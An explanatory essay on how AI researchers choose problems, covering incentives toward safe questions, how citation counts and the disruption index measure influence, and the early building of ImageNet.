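# Choosing research problems in AI: why successful work can still ask the wrong question

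## How researchers choose problems, and what makes a question wrong

Problem choice means deciding which question to work on, rather than how to answer it. Every research project in artificial intelligence (AI) starts with this choice, and a good answer does not make up for a badly chosen question. A team can run careful experiments, beat all earlier methods on a standard test and publish in a leading venue without changing how other researchers work. Few colleagues wanted ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, when its makers began to assemble it, but some years later it changed how computer-vision researchers worked.

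Machine-learning researchers compare methods mostly by benchmarks, fixed tasks with data and a score. A benchmark is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that can't be measured directly. Researchers who want a program that understands pictures cannot measure understanding, so they count how many photographs the program labels correctly. Games have also served as proxies. AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. The result was clear, but people disagreed about what it showed about intelligence outside the game. Local success, such as a record score or an accepted paper, means doing well by the measure a research community has set for a question, regardless of the question's worth.

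Researchers usually learn within months whether a project achieved its immediate goal, but it may take ten years to learn whether the question was worth asking. A project is therefore a research bet, a commitment of time and money to a question before anyone knows its worth. Past bets are a limited guide because of hindsight selection, the error of drawing rules from famous successes while ignoring similar bets that failed. Someone who studied only ImageNet might conclude that researchers should ignore sceptical colleagues. Testing that rule would also require looking at datasets that the sceptics were right about.

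### Hamming's question

The best-known advice on problem choice comes from Richard Hamming's talk *You and Your Research* (1986). Hamming was a mathematician who spent 30 years at Bell Telephone Laboratories, AT&T's research arm. He ate lunch with the physicists there until promotions and outside offers had taken away the interesting ones, and then he moved to the chemistry table. He asked the chemists what the important problems in their field were, and later which important problems they were working on. Finally he asked why they were doing their work if it was neither important nor likely to lead to anything important, and after that he had to eat with the engineers.

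One chemist stopped Hamming months later to say that the question had bothered him all summer and that he thought the exercise worthwhile. He soon became head of his department and eventually joined the National Academy of Engineering, while Hamming never heard of the others at the table again. This is weak evidence for the value of the question, because the chemist had not changed his research, and whatever let him take the question seriously may have earned him the promotion anyway.

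For Hamming, a problem's importance depends on whether anyone has what he called an attack, a reasonable idea of how to begin. Time travel, teleportation and anti-gravity would have enormous consequences, but to his knowledge nobody at Bell Labs worked on them, because nobody had an attack. In the article, he says flatly that the importance of a solution's results does not make the problem important. In the book chapter, he says only that a problem is important "partly" because a possible attack exists. The softer wording fits better with his other advice. Great scientists, he says, carry around 10 to 20 problems they cannot yet solve, and drop other work when they find a clue to one. On this view, a new method from a neighbouring field can suddenly make a problem worth working on. Hamming therefore advises working on the right problem at the right time and in the right way. He also warns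 that famous scientists can make the mistake of working only on important problems and neglecting small ones that might grow.

Hamming's evidence suffers from hindsight selection, which he partly admits. He acknowledges that he asked only people who had done great work whether it was worth the effort. He also noticed that colleagues who kept their office doors open got less done each day but tended to work on the right problems, though he concedes that this is only a correlation. But his claim that most scientists spend most of their time on problems they themselves consider unimportant does not depend on studying successful scientists, and it needs explaining.

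### Why safe questions attract researchers

Part of the explanation lies in what a career rewards. Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, built a mathematical model of a researcher who chooses how hard to work (*e*) and how risky a project to take on (*r*), each on a scale from 0 to 1. Risk here means the chance that a study yields nothing publishable even when the researcher gives full effort. Riskier studies are worth more when they do work out. The scientific community, which hands out jobs and honours, sees neither effort nor risk. It sees only the value *v* of what the researcher publishes, so it can attach its reward *w* only to that. The researcher then picks the *r* and *e* that make the following as large as possible:

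π = ∫ *u*(*w*(*v*)) *F*(d*v*; *r*, *e*) − *c*(*e*)

*F* is the distribution of outcomes for a given risk and effort, *c*(*e*) is the cost of the effort, and *u* measures how much a reward matters to the researcher. Each extra unit of reward matters less than the one before, which makes researchers unwilling to risk their livelihoods.

Rewarding failed projects would encourage researchers to take risks, but it would also reward idleness, because the community often can't tell whether a project failed because the researcher was daring or lazy. To keep people working, the community has to reward visible results, so researchers choose safe projects that reliably produce them. Gross and Bergstrom find that a planner who cared mainly about scientific progress could solve this problem by offering very large rewards for major discoveries. Researchers would then bear so much personal risk that they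 would be worse off, and since scientists largely set their own reward system, they don't choose such a system.

The model treats all researchers as identical and gives each of them a single study, so it explains the direction of the effect but not its size. It also leaves out projects with large teams, where everyone can see how much effort others make. An employer who can watch people work has less need to infer effort from publications. This may partly explain why Bell Labs could let its scientists spend years on a project before evaluating it, a practice described in the university news release *Pressure to 'publish or perish' may discourage innovative research, study suggests* (2015).

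Caution can spread even if researchers don't calculate any of this. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) simulates a community in which the habits of successful labs become more common over time, with 1,000 runs of 1,000 rounds for each setting. Risk-taking prevailed more often as the payoff for a risky success rose. Raising that payoff is an obvious remedy, but it requires someone to identify which work was high-risk and high-reward.

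Reviewers' preferences also matter, and the evidence on whether they favour novelty is mixed. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery*, cite an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues that randomly assigned evaluators to research proposals and found that highly novel proposals received lower scores. But *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of incentives in social psychology, cites a finding that novel submissions to 49 journals were more likely to be accepted. One difference is that a journal editor can see a finished result, while the reviewer of a proposal has to guess whether there will be one. That cannot fully explain the conflicting findings, because Liu and colleagues also cite a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals in which human reviewers were more likely to select the proposals that humans rated as novel. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, showed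 no such preference.

Authors and reviewers can also make each other more cautious. In a model by Liu and colleagues, authors choose between exploratory work and work aimed at acceptance, and reviewers choose between reading carefully and quickly checking for surface signs of merit. If *y* is the share of quick reviews, acceptance-oriented work has an advantage of α + β*y* over exploration. When α is negative and α + β is positive, exploration is the better choice only while *y* is below −α/β. If acceptance-oriented papers also add to reviewers' load, more of them make quick reviewing more tempting. Exploration with careful reviewing and acceptance-oriented work with quick reviewing can then both be stable, and an author who alone switches from the second state to exploration gains little. Liu and colleagues ran the model with illustrative numbers, so it describes a possible trap but does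 not measure how close any real conference is to it.

Data and hardware limit which problems researchers choose. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that machine-learning methods need a number to optimise and usually a large supply of data in a convenient format. Researchers who start from such a tool look for problems that suit it, which economists call "technology-push". In "demand-pull" research, they start from a need and build what it requires. An AI agent showed a similar leaning towards convenient problems in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026). People gave it only a broad area in one or two sentences, and across five runs it settled on questions for which data were openly available. Hardware also limits the choice, since a university group with a few graphics processors cannot test an idea whose effect appears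 only in a very large training run.

### How often scientists take the gamble

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans tried to measure problem choice directly in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013; published in the *American Sociological Review* in 2015). They took 6,455,756 abstracts from MEDLINE, the main index of biomedical literature, and built a network of chemicals, linking two chemicals when they appear together in an article. They used this network to sort research into kinds. A "repeat" returns to an existing link, a "new" link joins two known chemicals for the first time, and a "jump" brings in a chemical that nobody had studied before.

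Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links that scientists published were repeats, and 14.2% were new links or jumps. These proportions barely changed, although the ratio of unexplored links to known ones grew from 22 to 1 in 1983 to 188 to 1 in 2008. Most of the unexplored links are surely worthless, but Foster and colleagues argue that scientists were still passing up opportunities. The share of novel work is larger when whole papers are counted, because a paper contains many links and counts as novel if just one of them is new. By that measure, a little over 60% of papers had no new connection.

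More novel papers drew more citations (mentions in later papers' reference lists). Over the three years after publication, repeat papers averaged 8.38 citations, papers with a new link 11.00, and papers with a jump 12.90. Citations to the unusual papers also varied more, so more of those papers received little notice. To see whether the extra citations justify the risk, Foster and colleagues multiplied each average by the chance of getting published. By this measure, a new-link project matches a repeat if it is 76% as likely to be published (8.38 divided by 11.00), and a jump does if it is 65% as likely. If nine in ten repeat projects led to a paper, new-link projects would have to succeed about 69% of the time, and jumps about 58%.

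Foster and colleagues think it unlikely that risky projects succeed often enough to match the citations from safer work, and conclude that a scientist who wants citations should mostly stay with questions that have already been studied. This conclusion is a judgement, because their data include only projects that ended in a publication and the number of risky projects that failed is unknown. The result also comes from biomedical chemistry, where a failed experiment can take a year of lab work. A failed idea in machine learning may take an afternoon or use several million dollars of computing, so the success rate needed to justify the risk varies accordingly.

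Foster and colleagues found that articles by 7,594 winners of 137 prizes contained more jumps, and more new links within an established cluster of chemicals, than ordinary articles did. They read this as a sign that some scientists accept poor odds for a chance at lasting recognition. The prize data cannot show that taking those risks was wise, because there is no matching list of scientists who took as many risks and won nothing. Foster and colleagues leave open whether high achievers start more risky projects, have better foresight, or are luckier.

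In a companion study, researchers looked for a better collective strategy by testing thousands of strategies on a supercomputer, according to UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015). The efficient strategies grew riskier as a field matured, while real scientists moved closer to well-studied molecules.

### What AI tools do to the choice

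Hao, Xu and colleagues found signs that AI tools narrow the range of questions scientists study (*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, *Nature*, 2026). They analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics because they wanted to study scientists who use AI, not those who develop it. Using a language model to classify titles and abstracts, they identified 310,957 papers (0.75%) that used AI methods. The model scored 0.875 out of 1 against human experts' labels.

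Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. Successful people may simply take up new tools earlier, so the researchers also compared scientists with similar early careers, and the advantage remained.

To measure breadth of topic, Hao and colleagues used a second model that places each paper in a 768-dimensional space, with papers on similar subjects close together. The "knowledge extent" of a batch of papers is the distance from its centre to its farthest paper. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers, and AI papers had a smaller extent in more than 70% of about 200 subfields. This measure is crude because it depends on one outlying paper, but a measure of how evenly papers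 spread across the space supported the same conclusion. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which they take as a sign that people are crowding around a popular topic without forming a new field.

Hao and colleagues write in their abstract that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics, which is a stronger claim than their comparison supports. They found that AI papers cover a narrower range of topics than other papers, but they grant that they cannot fully establish cause. When they examined why some topics are crowded, they found that funding priority and a topic's earlier impact had almost nothing to do with it, while the availability of data seemed to matter a good deal.

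If data are the main constraint, a tool that supplies missing data should broaden research. One such tool is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which produced structures for proteins that laboratories had never worked out. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on those proteins rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins whose structures scientists already had. Early-stage drug development has so far shown no such shift. AI therefore does not always narrow research, and its effect seems to depend largely on whether a tool uses existing data or produces new data.

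### Three ways a question can be wrong

Many safe questions are good ones, because somebody has to check and extend what is already known. A question is wrong when a good answer to it would not bring the goal closer, and this can happen in three ways.

A proxy can fail to represent the goal. A school that wants educated pupils but rewards only exam marks may get pupils who are merely good at exams. Similarly, researchers can use sound methods and raise their scores every year without improving what they set out to improve. More work on the same measure will not reveal the problem, because the measure itself is at fault. Someone has to check the proxy against the goal by other means, and a community whose publications and careers are built around the measure has little reason to do so.

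A question can be wrong because a prerequisite is missing, even when the goal is right and the measure is sound. Einstein spent most of his later life on a unified theory of physics without significant results, and Hamming thought he had attacked the problem too early, or that it was perhaps the wrong problem. Hamming's uncertainty is reasonable, because a missing prerequisite looks much like ordinary difficulty to the person working on the problem. Whether that person's persistence counts as stubbornness or strong will depends on whether the missing piece arrives. Unlike a question with a bad proxy, such a question can become a good one without anybody rewording it, once somebody else supplies the missing method, data or machine. Work done in the meantime may be wasted, or it may prepare a team to move first.

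A field can work on improving one factor when the bottleneck is another. In *AI won't fix a broken system*, the neuroscientist and journalist Tim Requarth borrows the image of adding lanes to a highway when a tollbooth is causing the slowdown. The improvement is real and others can reproduce it, so the error is hard to see in any single paper. One test is to ask how much closer the goal would be if the factor were perfect. The answer can change, because the factor may start to matter once the bottleneck is removed, and work that helped nobody in one decade can be what a field needs in the next.

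## The century's most-cited papers: what a citation count records

Influence is hard to measure, so universities, funders and researchers mostly count citations instead. A list of the most-cited papers gives some idea of how well this proxy works. *The most-cited papers of the twenty-first century* (Pearson, Ledford and colleagues, April 2025), compiled for *Nature*, ranks the top 25 using five databases, according to the University of Toronto's *Four papers authored by U of T scholars*.

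The most-cited paper, published by Microsoft researchers in 2016, describes ResNet, a way to train neural networks (programs that learn from examples through layers of simple calculations) with many more layers than before. Its citation count ranged from 103,756 to 254,074 depending on the database, according to *The Most-Cited Papers of the Twenty-First Century*, Slashdot's summary of the analysis.

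The list includes seven more AI papers, according to a blog post that reproduces its AI entries under the same title, *The most-cited papers of the twenty-first century* (2025). One introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Another, ranked eighth, described AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the boom in deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks). The others cover random forests (a method that combines many decision trees), U-Net (a network for outlining structures in medical images), the scikit-learn software library, the ImageNet dataset, and a review article called "Deep learning".

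The list of the century's most-cited papers has none on mRNA vaccines, the gene-editing tool CRISPR, the detection of gravitational waves or the discovery of the Higgs boson. Second place went to a 2001 guide to analysing gene-expression data. DESeq2, a program for comparing gene activity between samples, came 18th, according to *The usefulness of tools*, a news item from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory. Few people would say that DESeq2 mattered more than mRNA vaccines, so the ranking must reflect something besides importance.

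### How far the databases disagree

Databases can differ by 150,000 citations for one paper because they cover different journals, conference proceedings and preprints. Van Noorden (2025) used three databases (Web of Science, OpenAlex and Scopus) to report how often papers from 2023 cited older work in *Science's golden oldies*, a companion feature to the *Nature* list. The table shows six of the ten most-cited works.

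| Work | Lowest count | Highest count | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet (2016) | 19,826 | 33,339 | 1.7 |
| Transformer (2017) | 9,395 | 19,348 | 2.1 |
| Random forests (2001) | 6,266 | 12,294 | 2.0 |
| Long short-term memory, an early language network (1997) | 2,394 | 12,355 | 5.2 |
| An approximation for the behaviour of electrons in materials (1996) | 14,338 | 17,540 | 1.2 |
| PRISMA 2020, a guideline for reporting systematic reviews (2021) | 13,115 | 13,443 | 1.0 |

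The AI papers have some of the widest gaps between databases, probably because AI researchers publish heavily at conferences and on preprint servers, which the databases cover unevenly. That can't be the whole reason, since the counts for a report on cancer statistics also differ by a factor of 2.3. Comparing two papers' counts means little unless both come from the same database, and a modest difference may disappear in another database.

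### Why methods, software and datasets collect citations

Scientists usually have to name the methods they use so that readers can judge the results, and they cite the source each time. Discoveries collect citations more slowly. The work behind mRNA vaccines is spread over many papers and several decades, so no single paper gets all the credit, and scientists often state well-known facts without a reference. The Higgs boson matters mainly to physicists, while people in almost any field may need a statistics package.

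Researchers can cite a method without reading the paper that introduced it. Kieron Burke, a co-author of the 1996 approximation in the table, told Van Noorden that he doubts many people read the original papers in his field. He thinks the habit of citing them arose partly because several approximations compete and it is important to specify which one a calculation used. A quarter of the 1996 paper's citations came from the previous two years, after universities and companies had invested in the search for new materials and many more people had a use for the paper.

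Citation counts can also miss influence. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-author of the 1997 paper on long short-term memory, complained to Van Noorden that some of the most famous AI papers fail to cite earlier work done when computing was millions of times more expensive. Schmidhuber is one of the pioneers whose credit is at stake. But if he is right about even a few cases, citations can go to whoever published an idea when others could use it rather than to whoever had it first.

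### Methods against benchmarks

Methods also collect far more citations than the benchmarks that show they work. Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, compared the two in the essay *The Second Half* (2025). The Transformer paper had more than 160,000 citations, while the report of WMT'14, the 2014 machine translation workshop whose tasks were the paper's main test, had about 1,300. Yao added that even ImageNet, the best-known benchmark of its time, had less than a third of the citations of AlexNet, the network that became famous by doing well on it.

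The translation comparison holds whichever database is used. Yao's citation counts for the Transformer paper and the WMT'14 report differ by a factor of more than 120, while the databases in the table differ by a factor of about two for the Transformer paper and at most about five for any paper. Even the lowest count of Transformer citations from 2023 alone, 9,395, is seven times what the WMT'14 report had received in about a decade.

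The ImageNet comparison is much less secure, because the difference is threefold and databases' citation counts for a single paper can differ by that much. ImageNet's makers published a second paper, about the annual contest that used the dataset, and researchers can cite either one. AlexNet and the original ImageNet paper are both on *Nature*'s list of the century's most-cited papers.

Yao took the comparison as a sign that AI researchers had valued new methods above new tasks. One reason he gave is that methods are more general, as when the Transformer spread from translation to images and many other uses. His reading of what the field rewarded is fair, but citation counts don't measure how much each paper influenced later work. Researchers can test a system on the WMT'14 data and name the benchmark without citing the report. The benchmark also influenced people who never cited it, because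 a new translation method had to do well on a standard test before others took it seriously.

### What a citation does in the paper that makes it

Researchers who want to separate influence from mention look at the purpose of each citation in the text. A citation may be there to provide background, credit a method used in the new work, or identify a rival system for comparison. Only some citations point to work that changed what the citing researchers did.

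Bornmann and Leibel (2025), in *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias*, cite evidence that around half of the citations in the Web of Science are background citations. They also cite a survey in which Teplitskiy and colleagues asked 9,380 authors in 15 fields about 17,154 of their own citations. Of these, 54% had little or no influence on the citing authors.

Bornmann and Leibel call a citation accurate if knowledge passed from the cited paper to the citing one. They distinguish noise, which is random variation in what authors choose to cite, from bias, which is a systematic preference, such as the tendency of medical authors to cite studies with statistically significant results. Noise mostly averages out over 100,000 citations, but bias does not, and famous papers probably attract routine citations because they are famous.

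Some citations are also attempts to raise someone's count. Clarivate, the company that runs the Web of Science, left mathematics out of its 2023 list of highly cited researchers because the field was too vulnerable to manipulation. In *Screening articles by citation reputation*, Safón, Docampo and Cram (2025) tried a different count for mathematics, giving more weight to citations from prestigious institutions and from journals where researchers at those institutions publish. The top of the new ranking was dominated by mathematicians whose peers acknowledge their influence, although they had fewer total citations than the highly cited group. The result is suggestive but partly circular, since admired mathematicians probably tend to work at prestigious institutions and cite one another.

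The role of a citation also changes as a paper ages. *The changing role of cited papers over time* (Lin, van Eck and colleagues, 2025) examined 883 papers from 2000 that had at least 1,000 citations each, using the full text of 220,335 later papers that cited them. At first, 36% of the citations appeared in the opening third of the citing paper and 37% in the final third, where authors usually discuss their results. In later years, 56% appeared in the opening third and only 19% in the final third. Authors also mentioned an older paper fewer times and more often grouped it with other references.

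Lin and colleagues interpret this as a move from real engagement towards background and symbolic citation. Their texts all come from Elsevier journals, which excludes the conferences where much AI research appears, but the pattern is plausible there too. A passing mention may mean that a paper never mattered much to the citing authors, or that everyone has accepted its idea and no longer needs to discuss it. In the second case, the paper may have had a great deal of influence.

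### Crystal: asking a language model which references mattered

Reading 200,000 papers by hand is impractical, so researchers have begun to use language models to judge citations. *Crystal* (Collison, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026) describes a classifier that processes all of a paper's references together. An earlier method by Arnaout and colleagues judged each citation only from the sentences around it, so the model had no information about how the same authors treated their other sources.

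Crystal starts with a paper and finds the later papers that cite it. For each later paper, it collects the reference list and the sentences in which each reference appears. A language model ranks the references and labels each as having high, medium or low impact on the citing paper. Because language models are sensitive to the order of a list, Crystal shuffles the references, repeats the ranking three times and keeps the most common label.

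Collison and colleagues tested Crystal on 1,783 citations that people had labelled as influential or not. Averaged over three language models, Crystal was 9.5 percentage points more accurate than the earlier method. But only about a third of the citations were influential, so a program that labelled every citation "not influential" would be right 67.1% of the time. The earlier method's accuracy ranged from 60.8% to 66.7%, and Crystal's from 65.4% to 78.6%. With one of the three models, Crystal was therefore less accurate than that program.

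Balanced accuracy is a fairer measure. It averages the success rates on influential and non-influential citations, so the trivial program scores 50%. Crystal scored between 71.1% and 75.8%, and the earlier method about 65%. Much of the improvement came from calling fewer citations influential. With Qwen3, an open language model, 70% of the citations that Crystal called influential really were, up from 44.5%, but it found only 53.3% of the influential citations, down from 76.7%.

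The improvement seems to come from comparing references. When Collison and colleagues had Qwen3 judge each citation separately, it gave the "high" label too freely, and only 46.8% of the citations it called influential actually were. Crystal tends to overrate work that authors describe at length and underrate work that they mention briefly or alongside several other references. It could therefore underrate essential software, which authors may credit in only half a sentence.

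Collison and colleagues also compared Crystal with the Test-of-Time award of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which honours papers 10 and 25 years after publication. They took ACL papers from 1996 and 2000, applied Crystal with Qwen3 to about 46,000 papers that cited them, and counted each ACL paper's high-impact citations. The three award winners among them all ranked in the top four for their year. A 1996 paper by Berger and colleagues on a statistical approach to language ranked first, with 712 high-impact citations. Another paper from that year had more citations overall but fewer high-impact ones.

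Three papers are a small sample, and a plain citation count might also have placed them near the top. The award also didn't always go to the paper with the most high-impact citations. Jean Carletta's 1996 paper on measuring agreement between people who label data won with 190, while a paper with 229 did not. Timing may explain part of the difference for the 2000 papers. The winner, by Daniel Gildea and Dan Jurafsky, ranked only fourth, but its high-impact citations held steady through 2025, while those of the papers above it peaked earlier and declined.

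### The disruption index

Crystal depends on the text of the citing papers, which is often behind a paywall. Another approach uses only reference lists and asks whether later researchers still cite the work that a paper built on. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith developed this measure, the disruption or CD index, for patents in 2017, and others soon applied it to scientific papers. For a paper of interest, the focal paper, the index is

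CD = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*)

*F* is the number of later papers that cite the focal paper but none of its references, *B* is the number that cite both the focal paper and at least one of its references, and *R* is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the focal paper. The index runs from −1 to 1. A high score means that later authors cite the paper in place of its predecessors, and a negative score means that they mostly cite it alongside them.

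Suppose *F* is 80, *B* is 20 and *R* is 100. The index is (80 − 20) / (80 + 20 + 100) = 60/200 = 0.3. If the same paper had built on much more famous work, *R* might be 1,900. The same papers would cite it, but the index would drop to 60/2,000, or 0.03.

This sensitivity to famous predecessors explains why most papers score close to zero. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*, rewrite the index as (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B*), divided by 1 + *R* / (*F* + *B*). In the two examples, the first part stays at 0.6 while the divisor rises from 2 to 20. They found that a paper's most-cited reference typically has about 119 times as many citations as the paper, and only about 1% of papers overtake that reference. They conclude that the index measures whether a paper displaces its most-cited reference, as James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on DNA displaced a rival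 model by Linus Pauling and Robert Corey.

An important paper need not displace earlier work. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, compare two Nobel-winning papers. Watson and Crick's paper has a disruptiveness score of 0.62 five years after publication. Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham's 1965 paper on calculating electronic structure scores −0.22, because it made the earlier theorems it used more valuable.

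Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026), in *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, tested how well the disruption index identifies honoured papers. They used 10.7 million papers and five sets of honoured ones, including papers linked to Nobel Prizes and Turing Awards. Their score is the chance that a random honoured paper ranks above a random other paper, so guessing gives 0.5. Citation counts averaged 0.95 and the disruption index averaged 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

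Zhou and colleagues warn that the comparison favours citation counts, because prize-winning papers collect very many citations. The index did much better, scoring 0.83, when Lin, Li and Wu asked 20 scholars to name disruptive papers and papers that extended earlier work, then tested whether it could tell the two kinds apart. Both results can be right, because the index may be poor at finding important papers in a large collection but reasonably good at sorting papers that experts already consider important.

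### Is science becoming less disruptive?

The index became widely known when Park and colleagues used it to argue that science had become less disruptive. They analysed 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million patents. The average score fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. The number of highly disruptive papers barely changed, so the average fell because many more low-scoring papers appeared. Park and colleagues also found, without relying on citations, that the wording of titles had become less varied.

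Holst, Algaba and colleagues argued in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) that missing data had produced much of the decline. If a database has no references for a paper, *B* and *R* are both zero, and the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. A bug in the plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers with a score of 1 from Park and colleagues' charts, but the averages still included them. When Holst and colleagues removed these papers, the decline almost disappeared. They also looked up 100 papers that a similar database listed without references, and 93 of them did have references. On this account, the falling curve mostly reflects better record-keeping. Papers with very few recorded references also tend to get inflated scores, according to *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025).

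Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that their critics had used worse data. The critics' database had about three times as many entries without references, and about a fifth of those the team could check were not research. They included editorials, obituaries and 456 *For Dummies* guides. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues looked up, 48 were in the Web of Science, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there. The team also pointed out that some foundational papers really do have no references.

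Park and colleagues then repeated their analysis with the critics' own correction for papers without references. The score still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, which they say is about the difference between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. The original drops were much larger, at 0.36 and 0.48, though the figures are not strictly comparable because the correction includes other adjustments. Even so, the first curves seem to have greatly exaggerated the decline, as the critics argued, but some of it seems to remain.

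*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline in disruptiveness. Three of its five authors also wrote the 2023 paper, and they found studies mainly by searching for work that cited that paper or three related ones. Many of the studies use similar citation measures, so they may share the same faults, though a few use text or business data instead. One of the exceptions found that AI research became more disruptive after 2014, but another study found that AI patents became less disruptive over two decades.

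Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, think the index should not count as a measure of innovation. They note that a paper with only three relevant later papers can score 0.33 if two of them cite it without citing its references and the third cites both. They also used data from a 2026 study in *Science* to rank countries by the share of their papers with a positive score. Iraq came first with 57.5% and Nigeria second with 56%, while China had 26.9%. These results are hard to explain as a ranking of breakthroughs. Larrègue and Gingras suspect that the index partly reflects the citing habits of small or poorly funded research systems, or a switch from international to local references, though they don't settle which.

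### A test for a shaping paper

Citation measures use what later authors wrote or listed, but a paper's influence also depends on what those authors would have done without it. A paper shaped later work if, without it, that work would have asked different questions or used different methods. No database can show this directly, but someone who knows the field can estimate it from a sample of that work.

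To judge how much a paper shaped later work, one can draw, say, 50 papers at random from those that cited it between five and ten years after it appeared, and consider what each research team would have done without it. If they would only have lost a sentence from the introduction, the earlier paper did not shape their work. If they would have picked a similar tool and got much the same result, it saved them some trouble. It shaped their work if they would have studied something else, or would have had to study the same question in a substantially different way. The sample should be random because it is easy to remember the few papers that a famous result changed and forget the many that mention it in passing.

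The sample should also include papers that used the work without citing it, which matters most for benchmarks. The WMT benchmarks shaped how the Transformer paper presented its result, because the result needed a respected translation test. But the workshop ran every year, and another year's test would probably have worked as well. This suggests that the yearly series shaped translation research more than the 2014 report did. Carletta's paper might have had more influence than its count of high-impact citations suggests. Reporting how far two labellers agreed takes only a line, but some researchers might not have reported it at all without the paper.

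Judging a paper's influence requires guessing how the field would have developed without it, and experts can disagree about that. It helps to check whether somebody else was close to the same result. If a rival would have published it a year later, the idea may have shaped the field even though the paper was replaceable, so the judge has to decide how long a delay counts. The judge also needs to know what researchers were doing before the paper appeared, because an existing trend can look like the paper's effect.

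The test works only on papers that already exist, so a researcher choosing a project has to predict the answers. It also measures the size of a change, not its value, so a paper that persuades a thousand people to work on an unhelpful question would pass easily.

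## ImageNet: a dataset few colleagues wanted

Around 2007, researchers in computer vision, the branch of AI that works with images, trained and tested their programs on small collections of photographs. The popular Caltech 101 had about 9,000 images in 101 categories, and a program usually learned each category from 15 to 30 of them. PASCAL VOC, a yearly contest, had only 20 categories, such as cars, cats and potted plants. Most researchers worked on algorithms. They hand-picked the visual features a program should look for, then trained a classifier to sort photographs by those features. This was often a support vector machine, which finds a boundary between groups of examples.

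Fei-Fei Li built Caltech 101 as a doctoral student working on object recognition, the task of naming what a picture shows. "We could write papers, no problem, but we did not have a breakthrough," she told the podcaster Tim Ferriss, in *Dr. Fei-Fei Li, The Godmother of AI*. By her account, the field was publishing papers without getting much closer to its goal. In January 2007 she became an assistant professor at Princeton and began planning a dataset that would cover almost every kind of object people see.

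Few colleagues saw the value of building ImageNet. Olga Russakovsky, who later joined the project as a graduate student, said that researchers won prestige by building models and that most found collecting data of little intellectual interest (Schwarz, 2025, *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind*).

### Why Li thought data was the bottleneck

Two dogs can look very different, and so can one dog photographed from the front and from the side. As Li and Krishna (2022) explain in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars*, a template for "dog" therefore needed to reflect a huge variety of pictures, but nobody could design one by hand from that many. Li concluded that even the best algorithm would fail on new photographs if its training data did not resemble the real world.

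Her evidence at the time was thin. While working on Caltech 101, she had noticed that algorithms, including her own, tended to do better with larger and more varied data. Machine-learning theory also gave her a reason to expect this, since a flexible model tends to memorise its examples when it has few of them. She also drew on estimates from psychology. Irving Biederman, who studied human vision, had estimated that people recognise about 30,000 kinds of object, and another estimate was that a six-year-old has seen about 3,000 distinct objects. These figures suggested how large a dataset should be if machines learned as children do, but they weren't evidence that machines learn that way.

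The first direct test came when the dataset was partly built. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, took 16 animal categories and tried to classify test photographs with a method that already existed. It breaks a photograph into small local descriptions *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, finds the closest match to each among the training images of a category *C*, and adds up the squared distances:

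*D*(*C*) = Σ ‖*d*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ(*C*)‖²

Here *d*ᵢ(*C*) is the closest match to *d*ᵢ in that category. The smaller the total, the better the category fits. The method did significantly better with all the images than with 100 per category, which supported Li. But even with 100 per category, it beat a cruder method that compared whole shrunken pictures and could use every image, so better algorithms and sharper pictures mattered too. The test also covered only 16 animals, which is weak evidence about thousands of categories.

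In 2008 Antonio Torralba and colleagues published Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures, and showed that simple methods could do reasonably well with that many. So Li slightly overstated her case when she told Ferriss that big data was a hypothesis everybody had missed.

### Building the dataset

Li took her categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and arranges them in a hierarchy, in which a husky is a kind of working dog, which is a kind of dog. She heard about it from Christiane Fellbaum, a linguist in the next office who had spent 20 years helping to build it. Li dropped verbs, adjectives and intangible nouns such as "truth", which left about 22,000 kinds of object. WordNet also separates the meanings of a word, so pictures of river banks and financial banks would go into different categories.

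The team then collected candidate photographs from image search engines. Only about a tenth of the results matched the category, and each engine returned a limited number, so the team needed many queries. For "whippet" they also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", and they translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced more than 10,000 candidates per category on average.

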